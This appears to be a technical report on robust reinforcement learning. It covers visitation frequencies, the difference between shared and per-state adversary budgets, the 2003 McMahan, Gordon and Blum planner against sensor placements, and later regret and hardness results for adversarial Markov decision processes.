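# Robust reinforcement learning against adversaries that target the states an agent visits most

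## Visitation frequencies, budgets and what the adversary knows

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a route planner, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Training usually takes place in a simulator or on recorded data, both of which differ from the world where the agent later works. Robust reinforcement learning addresses this gap by assuming an adversary, real or imagined, that can change the environment within stated limits. It aims to produce an agent that does as well as possible under the most harmful change those limits allow.

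The harm that change can do depends on the form of the limits and on what the adversary knows. An adversary that can do a fixed total amount of damage and knows where the agent spends its time will do the damage there. Researchers studied a planning game of this kind in 2003. Most robust planning after that gave each state its own limit, and work on a single limit for all states increased again only from 2023.

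### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, and a transition kernel $P$. The transition kernel, also called the dynamics, gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

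A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a more general one may use the whole history of play. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without an adversary, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and never randomizes. With an adversary this can fail, and the agent may have to randomize.

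Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and the return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the process stops for good. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$, and it satisfies

$$v^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v^\pi(s')\Big].$$

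So the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands.

### Counting visits

There is a second way to compute the return, and it matters more here. Instead of following the agent forward from each state, one counts how often it turns up in each place. The visitation frequency, or occupancy measure, of a policy is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

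*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quantity as the relative frequency of visits to a state-action pair, with later visits discounted more. *Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (2012) interprets the frequency of a state as the probability that the process stops there. Probabilities must sum to one, but the frequencies above sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so some authors multiply them by $1-\gamma$. This rescales every return by the same factor and does not change how policies rank.

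To get from visits to the return, take the expected discounted reward at each step, write it as a sum over state-action pairs of the probability of being there times the reward there, and then add up over time before adding up over pairs. The time sum is exactly $d^\pi(s,a)$, which leaves

$$\text{return} = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle.$$

The return is the inner product of a table of visit frequencies, $d^\pi$, and a table of rewards. If an adversary lowers the reward at $(s,a)$ by $\delta(s,a)$ while the policy stays fixed, the return falls by $\langle d^\pi, \delta\rangle$. The harm from a cut of a given size is therefore proportional to how often the policy visits that state-action pair, and does not depend on the original reward.

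In a small process from Grand-Clément's notes, the agent moves from a start state to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then returns to the start, where the reward is also 0. Suppose that it reaches the good state four times in five and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The visitation frequencies are then about 5.26 for the start state, 3.79 for the good state and 0.95 for the bad one, and the return is 3.79. Cutting the reward in the good state by 0.1 lowers the return by 0.38. The same cut in the start state, where the reward was already 0, lowers it by 0.53, because the agent visits that state every other step.

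Not every table of numbers is a possible table of visits. The frequencies have to satisfy a balance condition at each state,

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\, d(s,a),$$

which equates the time spent in $s'$ with the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from elsewhere. Any non-negative table that meets these conditions belongs to some stationary policy, and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for the state recovers the action probabilities. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point $d$ in a fixed region with flat faces. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, set up their game in these terms: the agent picks the visits and an implicit adversary picks the changes to the reward.

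### The worst case and the budget

Call the rewards and transition probabilities on which the agent trains the nominal model. The uncertainty set is the collection of reward functions or transition kernels from which the adversary may choose. It might contain, for instance, every kernel whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of the averages in a dataset. When only the rewards are in doubt, with uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$, the robust problem is

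$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \langle d^\pi, r\rangle.$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the policy $\pi$. The order of the two operations describes a game in which the agent first commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the model that minimizes that policy's return. The adversary often only represents ignorance of the true model, and some authors call it Nature.

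The size of the uncertainty set is the adversary's budget, which limits how far it may move the model from the nominal one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that too weak an adversary leaves out changes the agent will meet, while too strong a one makes the agent prepare for changes that could not happen.

The form of the budget matters as much as its size. With separate budgets, each state or state-action pair has its own limit. The adversary will use every limit in full, because doing harm in one place doesn't reduce what it can do elsewhere. The set of changes it can make is then called rectangular, or more specifically s-rectangular if the limits attach to states and sa-rectangular if they attach to state-action pairs. With a shared budget, one limit covers all states together, so using more of it in one state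 leaves less for the others. The set is then called non-rectangular or coupled.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the only reason to give each state a separate budget is computational. Separate budgets let a planner work state by state, but they also make it guard against the worst case in every state at once. In the paper's example, a self-driving car this cautious about its rewards may never approach its destination. A shared budget requires setting one number, which the researchers suggest interpreting as the attacker's budget.

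Changes to the dynamics are harder to analyse than changes to the reward because they alter the visitation frequencies, which reward changes leave fixed. The transition kernel appears in the balance conditions that these frequencies satisfy, so a small change in one state can alter how often the agent reaches distant ones. The return is then no longer linear in what the adversary controls, since it contains products of transition probabilities along each path.

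*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies a different threat, an adversary that misreports the state but leaves rewards and dynamics unchanged. For example, a car with a faulty GPS reading may plan a route that would be sensible from the reported position, and hit a wall. In the paper's three-state toy problem, the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns zero reward when the adversary misreports every state, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. The paper's bound on the damage depends on how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the true state and the states the adversary can report instead, and does not include visitation frequencies.

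Reward poisoning is a more closely related problem. As Gadot and colleagues explain, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that will teach the agent a policy of the attacker's choosing. The robust agent instead takes the size of the change as given and tries to perform well despite it.

### Two routes and three adversaries

Suppose an agent chooses between route A, with reward 1.0, and route B, with reward 0.9. It takes A with probability $x$ and B otherwise. This is its only decision, so the visitation frequencies of A and B are $x$ and $1-x$, and the nominal return is $1.0\,x + 0.9\,(1-x)$. Without an adversary, the agent should always take A.

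An adversary now has a budget of 0.5 for cutting the rewards. If each route had its own budget, the adversary would have nothing to decide. With one budget for both, where it cuts depends on $x$, on how cuts to the two routes add up against the 0.5, and on what the adversary can see. There are three cases for what it can see.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between adversaries with local and global information. A local adversary knows the current state and the agent's action probabilities there, while a global adversary knows how often the agent visits every state. At a single fork in the road, both have the same information because the action probabilities are the visitation frequencies. In a network with a thousand forks, the local adversary knows how the agent would choose at a given fork but not whether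 it ever gets there, so only the global adversary can tell a busy junction from an empty one.

An adaptive adversary watches the actual play. If the agent flips a coin to choose between routes A and B, the adversary sees which route it takes and cuts the reward there. Randomizing can therefore hide the agent's route from an adversary that knows only $x$, but not from an adaptive one. What the adversary can do also depends on whether it moves before or after seeing the agent's action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock against uncertain demand. If the adversary may respond to the order itself, it can make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, which is unrealistic for most markets. It can't do this if it must set the odds of demand before seeing the order. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive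 Adversary* (2026), the adversary likewise uses the history to select the type of each incoming request, but it does so before the firm draws its response.

Memory can also help an adversary that falsifies observations. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) contains a two-stage game in which the adversary misreports states differently depending on which of two opening actions the agent took. This holds the agent to a value of zero, which it could have secured by ignoring the reports.

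Whether a shared budget limits the adversary also depends on what the adversary sees. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that picks a new kernel at every step, each from the same uncertainty set, after seeing the current state and action. Against a stationary policy, its worst case is the same as if every state-action pair had a separate budget. Only the kernel's entry for the current state-action pair affects the next transition, so the adversary can use the full budget there and use it again at the next pair. A shared budget therefore binds only if the adversary has to commit to one kernel. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) defines its adversary as one that chooses a single kernel and keeps it for the entire horizon.

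The agent's knowledge also matters. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has one state and two actions, and the adversary chooses in advance which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. If the agent cannot see its rewards, the best it can do is toss a fair coin at every step, for an expected return of 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Seeing the rewards raises this to 9.5, because the agent learns from its first reward which action is better. This advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose any mixture of the two reward tables, because it can then give both actions a reward of one half, leaving the agent nothing to learn.

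The global adversary is the main subject from here on. It knows the policy and the nominal model, so it can compute the full table of visits, but it does not see the outcome of any particular coin flip. It moves once, after the agent has fixed its policy, and the altered model then stays in place. In the two-route example, it learns $x$ and decides how to divide its budget of 0.5 before the agent sets off.

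## 2003: a planner against an adversary that places costs after seeing the plan

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a mapped building while an opponent tries to watch it. The opponent has a fixed number of sensors, such as surveillance cameras, and places them after the planner has chosen a policy. The robot cannot detect the sensors, but the planner knows what a sensor would see from each position. It can therefore turn every allowed placement into a cost vector, a table that adds a cost to each state under observation. The fixed number of sensors is what this report calls a shared budget, because a camera that watches one corridor is not watching another.

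### The matrix game

The robot's trip ends at the goal, so its visits need no discounting. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ under a cost vector $c$ is then $\langle d^\pi, c\rangle$, the same inner product as before with costs in place of rewards. McMahan and colleagues model this as a zero-sum matrix game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Each row is a deterministic policy, each column is one of the $k$ cost vectors the opponent can choose, and each entry is the expected cost of that policy under that vector.

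A planner that commits to a single row usually does badly. Take the two routes from the previous section, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and let the adversary spend its whole budget of 0.5 on one of them. The planner's rewards are:

| | Adversary cuts A | Adversary cuts B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner takes A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Planner takes B | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Always taking A guarantees the planner 0.5, and always taking B guarantees 0.4. If the planner takes A with probability $x$, it expects $0.9 - 0.4x$ when the adversary cuts A and $0.4 + 0.6x$ when it cuts B. These are equal at $x = 0.5$, where the planner expects 0.7 whatever the adversary does. The adversary can keep the planner from expecting more than 0.7 by cutting A with probability 0.6. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in every finite zero-sum game, the most one side can guarantee itself on average equals the least the other can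 hold it to. The adversary therefore gains nothing from moving second when both sides can randomize, as long as it sees only the planner's probabilities and not the route the planner draws.

Writing out the whole matrix is hopeless for a real map. A grid of 54 by 45 cells with 16 possible moves in each has $16^{2430}$ deterministic policies. Visitation frequencies avoid the problem. The visits of a random mixture of policies are the weighted average of their separate visits, and some stochastic policy produces exactly that average. The planner can therefore search over $d$ directly with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

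$$\min_{d \ge 0,\ z}\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d, c_j\rangle \le z \ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,k, \quad d \text{ satisfies the balance conditions.}$$

Here $z$ is the worst-case cost. The program has one variable per state-action pair plus one for $z$. Every linear program has a companion program called its dual, and solving the dual of this one gives the opponent's best mixture of sensor placements.

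The method assumes that the robot cannot see its costs. If it could, it might start down a corridor, check for a camera and turn back. The task would then be a partially observable decision process, a class of problem that is hard to solve even approximately. McMahan and colleagues accept that their planner cannot make such checks, and argue that the assumption fits when the sensors are undetectable or when the robot has already lost by the time it detects one.

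The method also applies when there is no real opponent. In another of the paper's examples, three judges score a welding robot on speed, power use and precision, and any of them can eliminate it. Treating each judge's preferences as a cost vector yields the policy whose lowest score is highest. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) extends the game from a finite list of cost vectors to any convex set, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. This covers an adversary that can divide a budget freely among states.

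### Planning by best response

The linear program is still slow on large maps, and it makes no use of the fast algorithms that exist for planning against known costs. McMahan and colleagues call such an algorithm an oracle: given a cost vector, it returns the best policy. Their single-oracle algorithm builds up the game one policy at a time:

1. Start with some mixture of cost vectors, for example the uniform one, and an empty list of policies.
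2. Average the cost vectors according to the mixture and run the oracle on the result. If the policy it returns is already on the list, stop. Otherwise add it.
3. Find the opponent's best mixture against a planner that may use only the policies on the list, which takes a small linear program. Return to step 2.

In the two-route example, the adversary's uniform mixture gives average rewards of 0.75 on A and 0.65 on B, so the oracle returns A. With only A on the planner's list, the adversary always cuts A. The oracle then returns B, which now has a reward of 0.9. With both routes on the list, the adversary's best mixture cuts A with probability 0.6. Both routes then have an average reward of 0.7, so the oracle finds no better route and the algorithm stops. The small program's dual variables give the planner's mixture, which takes each route with probability 0.5.

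The planner can also stop early with a known margin of error, because the value of the game lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the return that the routes on the list guarantee. The oracle's latest answer gives the upper bound, which is the most the planner could earn against the current mixture. In the example, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9 after one route and meet at 0.7 after two.

Single-oracle planning still needs every cost vector in memory. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, and the planner cannot treat the sensors separately if a cell costs the same whether one sensor sees it or both do. The double-oracle algorithm therefore keeps a short list of policies for the planner and a short list of cost vectors for the adversary. Each round, it solves the small game between the two lists, finds each player's best response to the other's current mixture, and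 adds both responses. When neither response is new, neither player can gain by deviating, so the solution of the small game also solves the full one. This must happen eventually because the lists cannot grow forever. In the worst case they grow to include every policy and cost vector, and the method is slower than solving the full game directly. But the researchers expected that most policies, such as those with long detours or loops, would never be added.

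They tested this on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University that they had furnished with overturned tables and boxes for robot laser tag. Each cell in which a sensor saw the robot added a cost of between 10 and 20, depending on the distance to the sensor, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. In one case, the opponent could place a sensor at any of four locations, facing any of eight directions, and it put 99% of its probability on four of those 32 placements. The robot spread its trips over several paths to three goals. The planner's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and the opponent's oracle checked every placement. The table compares the method's running times with those of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the full linear program.

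| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not run | 39.8 s | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not run | 41.1 s | 15 |

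The 476-fold speedup on problem E overstates the advantage because CPLEX was running short of memory on C, D and E. Problems A and B give a fairer comparison, with speedups of 30 and 12 times. The oracle times also leave out some overhead from calling the solver. The double-oracle method beat the single-oracle one on all seven problems, with the largest margins where there were many placements. Oracle calls took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster planner would speed up the whole method almost in proportion.

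Later researchers continued to pair a policy player with a cost player. They used neural networks for both players from 2017, and in 2021 they applied the pairing to objectives that are not linear in the agent's visits.

### Costs that keep changing

McMahan and colleagues also mention a repeated version, in which the planner faces a new cost vector each time and can learn only from earlier ones. The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single policy would have earned on the same sequence. A learner "has no regret" if this difference, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

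The two versions are connected. Suppose the opponent picks from the same set of cost vectors every time. For any sequence it picks, some fixed policy does at least as well on the average vector as the value of the one-shot game. A learner with no regret therefore does at least that well on average, and better if the opponent plays badly.

*Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) lets the rewards change at every step while the dynamics stay fixed and known. Its example is a long road trip on which the roads stay the same but traffic changes, and the radio reports conditions everywhere after the fact. There are far too many policies to treat each one as an expert and use a standard method to learn which to trust. The algorithm instead runs a separate experts method in each state, which chooses among the actions there and shifts weight toward those that have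 done well. It scores each action by its long-run value, $Q_{\pi}(s,a)$, which is how much more than its average reward the agent collects if it takes $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$.

This works because of an identity about visits. For policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with average rewards $\rho(\pi)$ and $\rho(\pi')$,

$$\rho(\pi') - \rho(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,\pi') - Q_\pi(s,\pi)\big],$$

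where $Q_\pi(s,\pi')$ is the value of choosing the next action by $\pi'$, and $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the long-run share of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $s$. Let $\pi'$ be the best fixed policy in hindsight. Its visits stay the same over time because the dynamics do, so the total regret is a fixed weighted average of the regrets in individual states, and each local method keeps its own regret small. The remaining error comes from the agent's actual visits lagging behind its changing policy, and the local methods limit this by changing their choices slowly. After $T$ steps the average regret is at most of order $\tau^2\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ measures how quickly the process forgets its starting state. The number of states does not appear.

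Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, give a method that needs less computation but whose regret falls more slowly. Their learner divides time into slowly lengthening phases. At the start of each phase, it solves the ordinary planning problem for the average of all rewards so far, then follows the solution with a little random noise added to its choices to keep the policy from changing abruptly between phases. Average regret falls at a rate close to $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for Even-Dar and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues prove that it vanishes with probability one, not only in expectation. Both papers assume that the learner sees the whole reward table after each step. Neu, György and colleagues (2010), in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, let the learner see only the rewards it collects. Their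 bound on total regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

### Opponents that react

All these guarantees require an oblivious opponent, one whose sequence of rewards does not depend on what the learner does. Yu and colleagues show why with a three-state example. From state 1, the agent goes left to state 2 or right to state 3, and then returns. The opponent watches each choice and puts a reward of 1 on the side the agent did not choose, so the agent earns nothing under any policy. With those same rewards, the better of "always left" and "always right" would have earned a reward on about half the trips or more, so the agent's average regret never vanishes.

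Part of the problem is that regret holds the recorded rewards fixed, which is a fair comparison only if they would have been the same under another policy. In this example they would have changed. An agent that had gone left every time would also have earned nothing, because the opponent would have moved the reward to the right. In the standard experts problem, which has no states, learners can still achieve no regret against a reactive opponent, since it must set the rewards before seeing the current choice. Here the agent chooses one step before it collects the reward, and the opponent uses that step to move it. This is the adaptive adversary of the previous section. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, likewise measure expected return rather than the return along one path, because an adversary that responds to the path would be too powerful.

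### When the transitions change too

When the transitions are fixed, the set of achievable visit frequencies is fixed too. Learning against changing costs then means choosing a point in that set before each new cost vector arrives. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) makes this reduction explicit. If the opponent can also change the transitions, the set changes with them.

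Even-Dar and colleagues had already shown in 2004 that this makes the problem computationally hard. They encode a logical formula as a decision process in which each state stands for a variable and each action for a truth value, so a policy assigns a value to every variable. The opponent then takes the agent through the formula one clause at a time. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 87.5% of the best fixed policy's reward, because it would satisfy more clauses than is possible in polynomial time. The result holds even if the opponent is oblivious and reveals each change afterwards.

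Revealed transitions are not especially hard to learn from if computation is ignored. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives regret bounds for a learner that treats every policy as an expert, and therefore needs few episodes but an enormous amount of computation. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound is of order $\sqrt{H^3 S N \log A}$. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) prove in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

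The problem is much harder when the learner sees only its own path. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies an opponent that knows the learner's algorithm and fixes a different kernel and different losses for every episode in advance. Earlier methods estimated an average kernel and planned with it, but the visits this kernel predicts can differ from the average visits across episodes. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, both open in half the episodes and both closed in the rest. The agent gets through half the time. A learner that averages the kernels treats the bridges as independent, each open half the time, and expects to get through only a quarter of the time.

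The rule that an agent needs to look only at its current state can also fail when the kernel changes. In a counterexample by Wang, Ji and colleagues, the opponent plays one kernel in three of five episodes and another in the remaining two. Both kernels lead to the same final decision, but the right action depends on which one is in force. A Markov policy, which sees only the current state, does best by choosing the action that suits the more common kernel, for an average loss of 2/5. The previous state reveals the kernel, so a policy that remembers it has a loss of zero.

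Their algorithm therefore learns over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's action probabilities, which the learner knows, and the transition probabilities, which it doesn't. After each episode, the learner divides the observed loss by the product of the action probabilities and adds the result to a running total for that trajectory, without estimating any transition probabilities. It then picks the next policy to minimize the total plus an entropy term that discourages abrupt changes. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H N}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ now count the states and actions at each step, and the researchers prove a matching lower bound. The exponent makes the guarantee purely theoretical. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the lower bound implies that regret grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes for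 roughly the first ten billion episodes.

Schlisselberg and colleagues ask how much of this cost remains if the opponent controls only $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps, as when a network has one vulnerable router. Older bounds that grow with the total amount of tampering don't help, because a single step that changes drastically in every episode already makes them linear in $N$. The new method separates what the opponent controls from what it does not. For each visit, it also records the condition $c$ under which the visit occurred: the state, action and next state at every earlier adversarial step. The ordinary visitation frequency in episode $k$ then splits into

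$$d_k(s,a) = \sum_c \mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

The factor $\varrho_k(c)$ is the probability that the opponent's transitions in that episode produce the recorded moves. The conditioned frequency $\mu$ depends only on the policy and the steps the opponent can't alter, so it is the same in every episode, and the learner can optimize over it as earlier algorithms did over $d$. Regret against the best history-dependent policy is of order $H S^{\Lambda}\sqrt{N S A^{\Lambda+1}}$, which is exponential in the number of vulnerable steps but not in the length of the episode. If those steps are consecutive and the benchmark is the best Markov policy, the bound falls to $H\sqrt{N S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}}$, though the algorithm that achieves it is computationally inefficient. Both bounds require the learner to know which steps are vulnerable. If it doesn't, it can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible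 set of $\Lambda$ steps and learn which copy to follow, but its regret then grows as $N^{2/3}$ instead of $N^{1/2}$.

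## 2005 to 2016: a separate budget for each state

McMahan and colleagues' method relies on the return being linear in what the opponent controls. Most later work on robust planning dealt with uncertain dynamics, where the return is not linear. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that planning stays tractable if each state-action pair has its own limit on uncertainty. Grand-Clément traces uncertainty sets of this form to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied a looser form with one limit per state, which they named s-rectangular, and proved that the problem is intractable for general uncertainty sets.

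### Two definitions and one recursion

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be an uncertainty set of transition kernels. It has a separate budget for each state-action pair if it is a product

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa},$$

where each $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is a set of distributions over the next state. The adversary can then combine any choice for one pair with any choice for another. The set has a separate budget for each state if $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, where each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives a distribution for every action in $s$. One limit can then cover all the actions in a state. For example, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets in which the deviations for all actions in a state may add up to at most $\kappa$. They note that this typically gives better policies than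 a budget per pair, for instance when the set comes from data, because the adversary can no longer make every action as bad as possible at once.

Planners solve both versions with the robust Bellman recursion, which adds a minimum to the equation for ordinary planning:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

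One starts with any guess for $v$, computes the right-hand side in every state, and repeats with the result. This converges because the recursion is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together. If they differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the sums on the right differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$ for every policy and kernel, and taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot increase this difference. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it.

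Separate budgets guarantee that the recursion converges to the right answer. The adversary's worst choices in the individual states always combine into one kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, which is the worst kernel from every starting state. Grand-Clément explains that the adversary faces an ordinary decision process against a fixed policy. Its actions in state $s$ are the elements of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed.

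When each state-action pair has its own budget, the worst distribution for an action does not depend on how often the agent takes it, so the agent can compare the worst-case values of its actions and always take the best one. When the actions in a state share a budget, the agent may have to randomize, sometimes with irrational probabilities. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément's notes with $\gamma = 1/2$, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

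Per-state sets also have to be convex for a stationary policy to be optimal. Suppose that in the first section's process with a good and a bad state, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, but the adversary decides which is which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and guarantees 2.37. A policy that bases later choices on the outcome of its first trip guarantees 4.29. As in the first section's example with hidden rewards, this advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose any mixture of the two kernels.

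### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding even the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round tour of a map of one-way streets can visit every junction exactly once.

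Each of the $n$ junctions becomes a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 at the starting junction and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the streets, provided that the probabilities leading into each state also sum to 1. It tries to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the expected time until the agent's next visit to the start to $n$ steps, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary achieves this minimum only if the agent comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a full tour. Computing the worst-case return therefore determines whether a tour exists.

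The condition on incoming probabilities couples the states. Without it, each state would have its own budget, and the recursion would solve the problem quickly.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, examine what kind of set the original 2013 proof requires. That proof turns each constraint of an integer program, an optimization problem over whole numbers, into a linear constraint on the kernel, so it applies to sets bounded by many linear constraints but not to a single norm ball. Researchers working on shared dynamics budgets made use of this gap in 2025.

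None of this applies to rewards, because McMahan and colleagues' linear program could already handle a shared reward budget. Planners who gave each state a separate reward budget accepted extra pessimism even though the problem was solvable without it.

### Visits weight the damage but do not direct it

Reward budgets show most clearly what separate limits do to the adversary. Gadot and colleagues list the loss that each kind of budget causes. If the adversary can lower the reward of each pair by up to $\alpha(s,a)$, the return falls by

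$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a).$$

With a budget per state, the cuts $\delta(s,a)$ to the actions in $s$ must have a $p$-norm of at most $\alpha(s)$. The adversary maximizes $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\delta(s,a)$ under this limit, and Hölder's inequality gives the maximum as $\alpha(s)\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$ and $\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|_q = (\sum_a \pi(a|s)^q)^{1/q}$. Writing $d^\pi(s)$ for the total visits to $s$, the return falls by

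$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\alpha(s)\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|_q.$$

The norm is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and smaller if it randomizes. For two equally likely actions and $q = 2$, it is 0.71. A budget per state therefore favors policies that randomize within each state.

In both formulas, the adversary maximizes the loss in each state separately, and the visits only multiply that maximum. The factor $d^\pi(s)$ scales all the adversary's options in $s$ equally, so it does not change which one is worst. The adversary needs at most the action probabilities in each state and is therefore the local adversary from the first section.

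A uniform budget per state-action pair therefore does not change which policy is best. If $\alpha(s,a)$ is the same number $\alpha$ everywhere, every policy loses $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, because the visitation frequencies always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The two-route example shows this too. If the adversary can cut the reward by up to 0.5 on each route, route A is worth 0.5 and route B 0.4 in the worst case, so an agent that takes A with probability $x$ earns $0.4 + 0.1x$. The best policy is always to take A, which earns 0.5. Against the shared budget of the previous section, this policy also guarantees 0.5, but an even mixture of the routes guarantees 0.7. Separate budgets therefore lower the planner's estimate and also lead it to a policy that does worse against the shared budget than the even mixture.

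### What the recursion computes under a shared budget

The proof that the robust Bellman recursion is a contraction makes no use of separate budgets. A planner can run it on a shared budget, and it will converge to a definite answer, but generally not to the right one. Gadot and colleagues prove this for rewards, following a similar result for dynamics by Wiesemann and colleagues. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of reward tables with a shared budget, and let $C(\mathcal{R})$ be the smallest set containing it that has a separate budget for each state. The argument has three steps:

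1. In state $s$, the recursion uses only the rewards for actions in $s$. The rest of the table has no effect on the minimum.
2. The rewards that $\mathcal{R}$ allows in $s$ are exactly those that $C(\mathcal{R})$ allows there. The larger set only adds new combinations across states.
3. Both sets therefore give the same minimum in every state, and so the same recursion and the same solution. That solution is correct for $C(\mathcal{R})$, because it has separate budgets.

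In effect, the recursion gives the adversary its whole budget again in every state. Suppose that chance sends the agent to one of 100 forks, each with its own copy of routes A and B, and that the adversary can divide a total budget of 0.5 among them as it likes. The recursion allows a cut of 0.5 at every fork, so it produces a policy that takes each route half the time and computes a guaranteed return of 0.7. With the budget shared across the network, the agent should always take A. The adversary can then do no better than use its whole budget on one fork, which the agent meets once in 100 trips, so the guaranteed return is 0.995.

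A shared budget can also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts. In another example from Grand-Clément's notes, only the first reward counts, and the adversary chooses a single number $t$ between 0 and 1 that affects two states:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| State 1 | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

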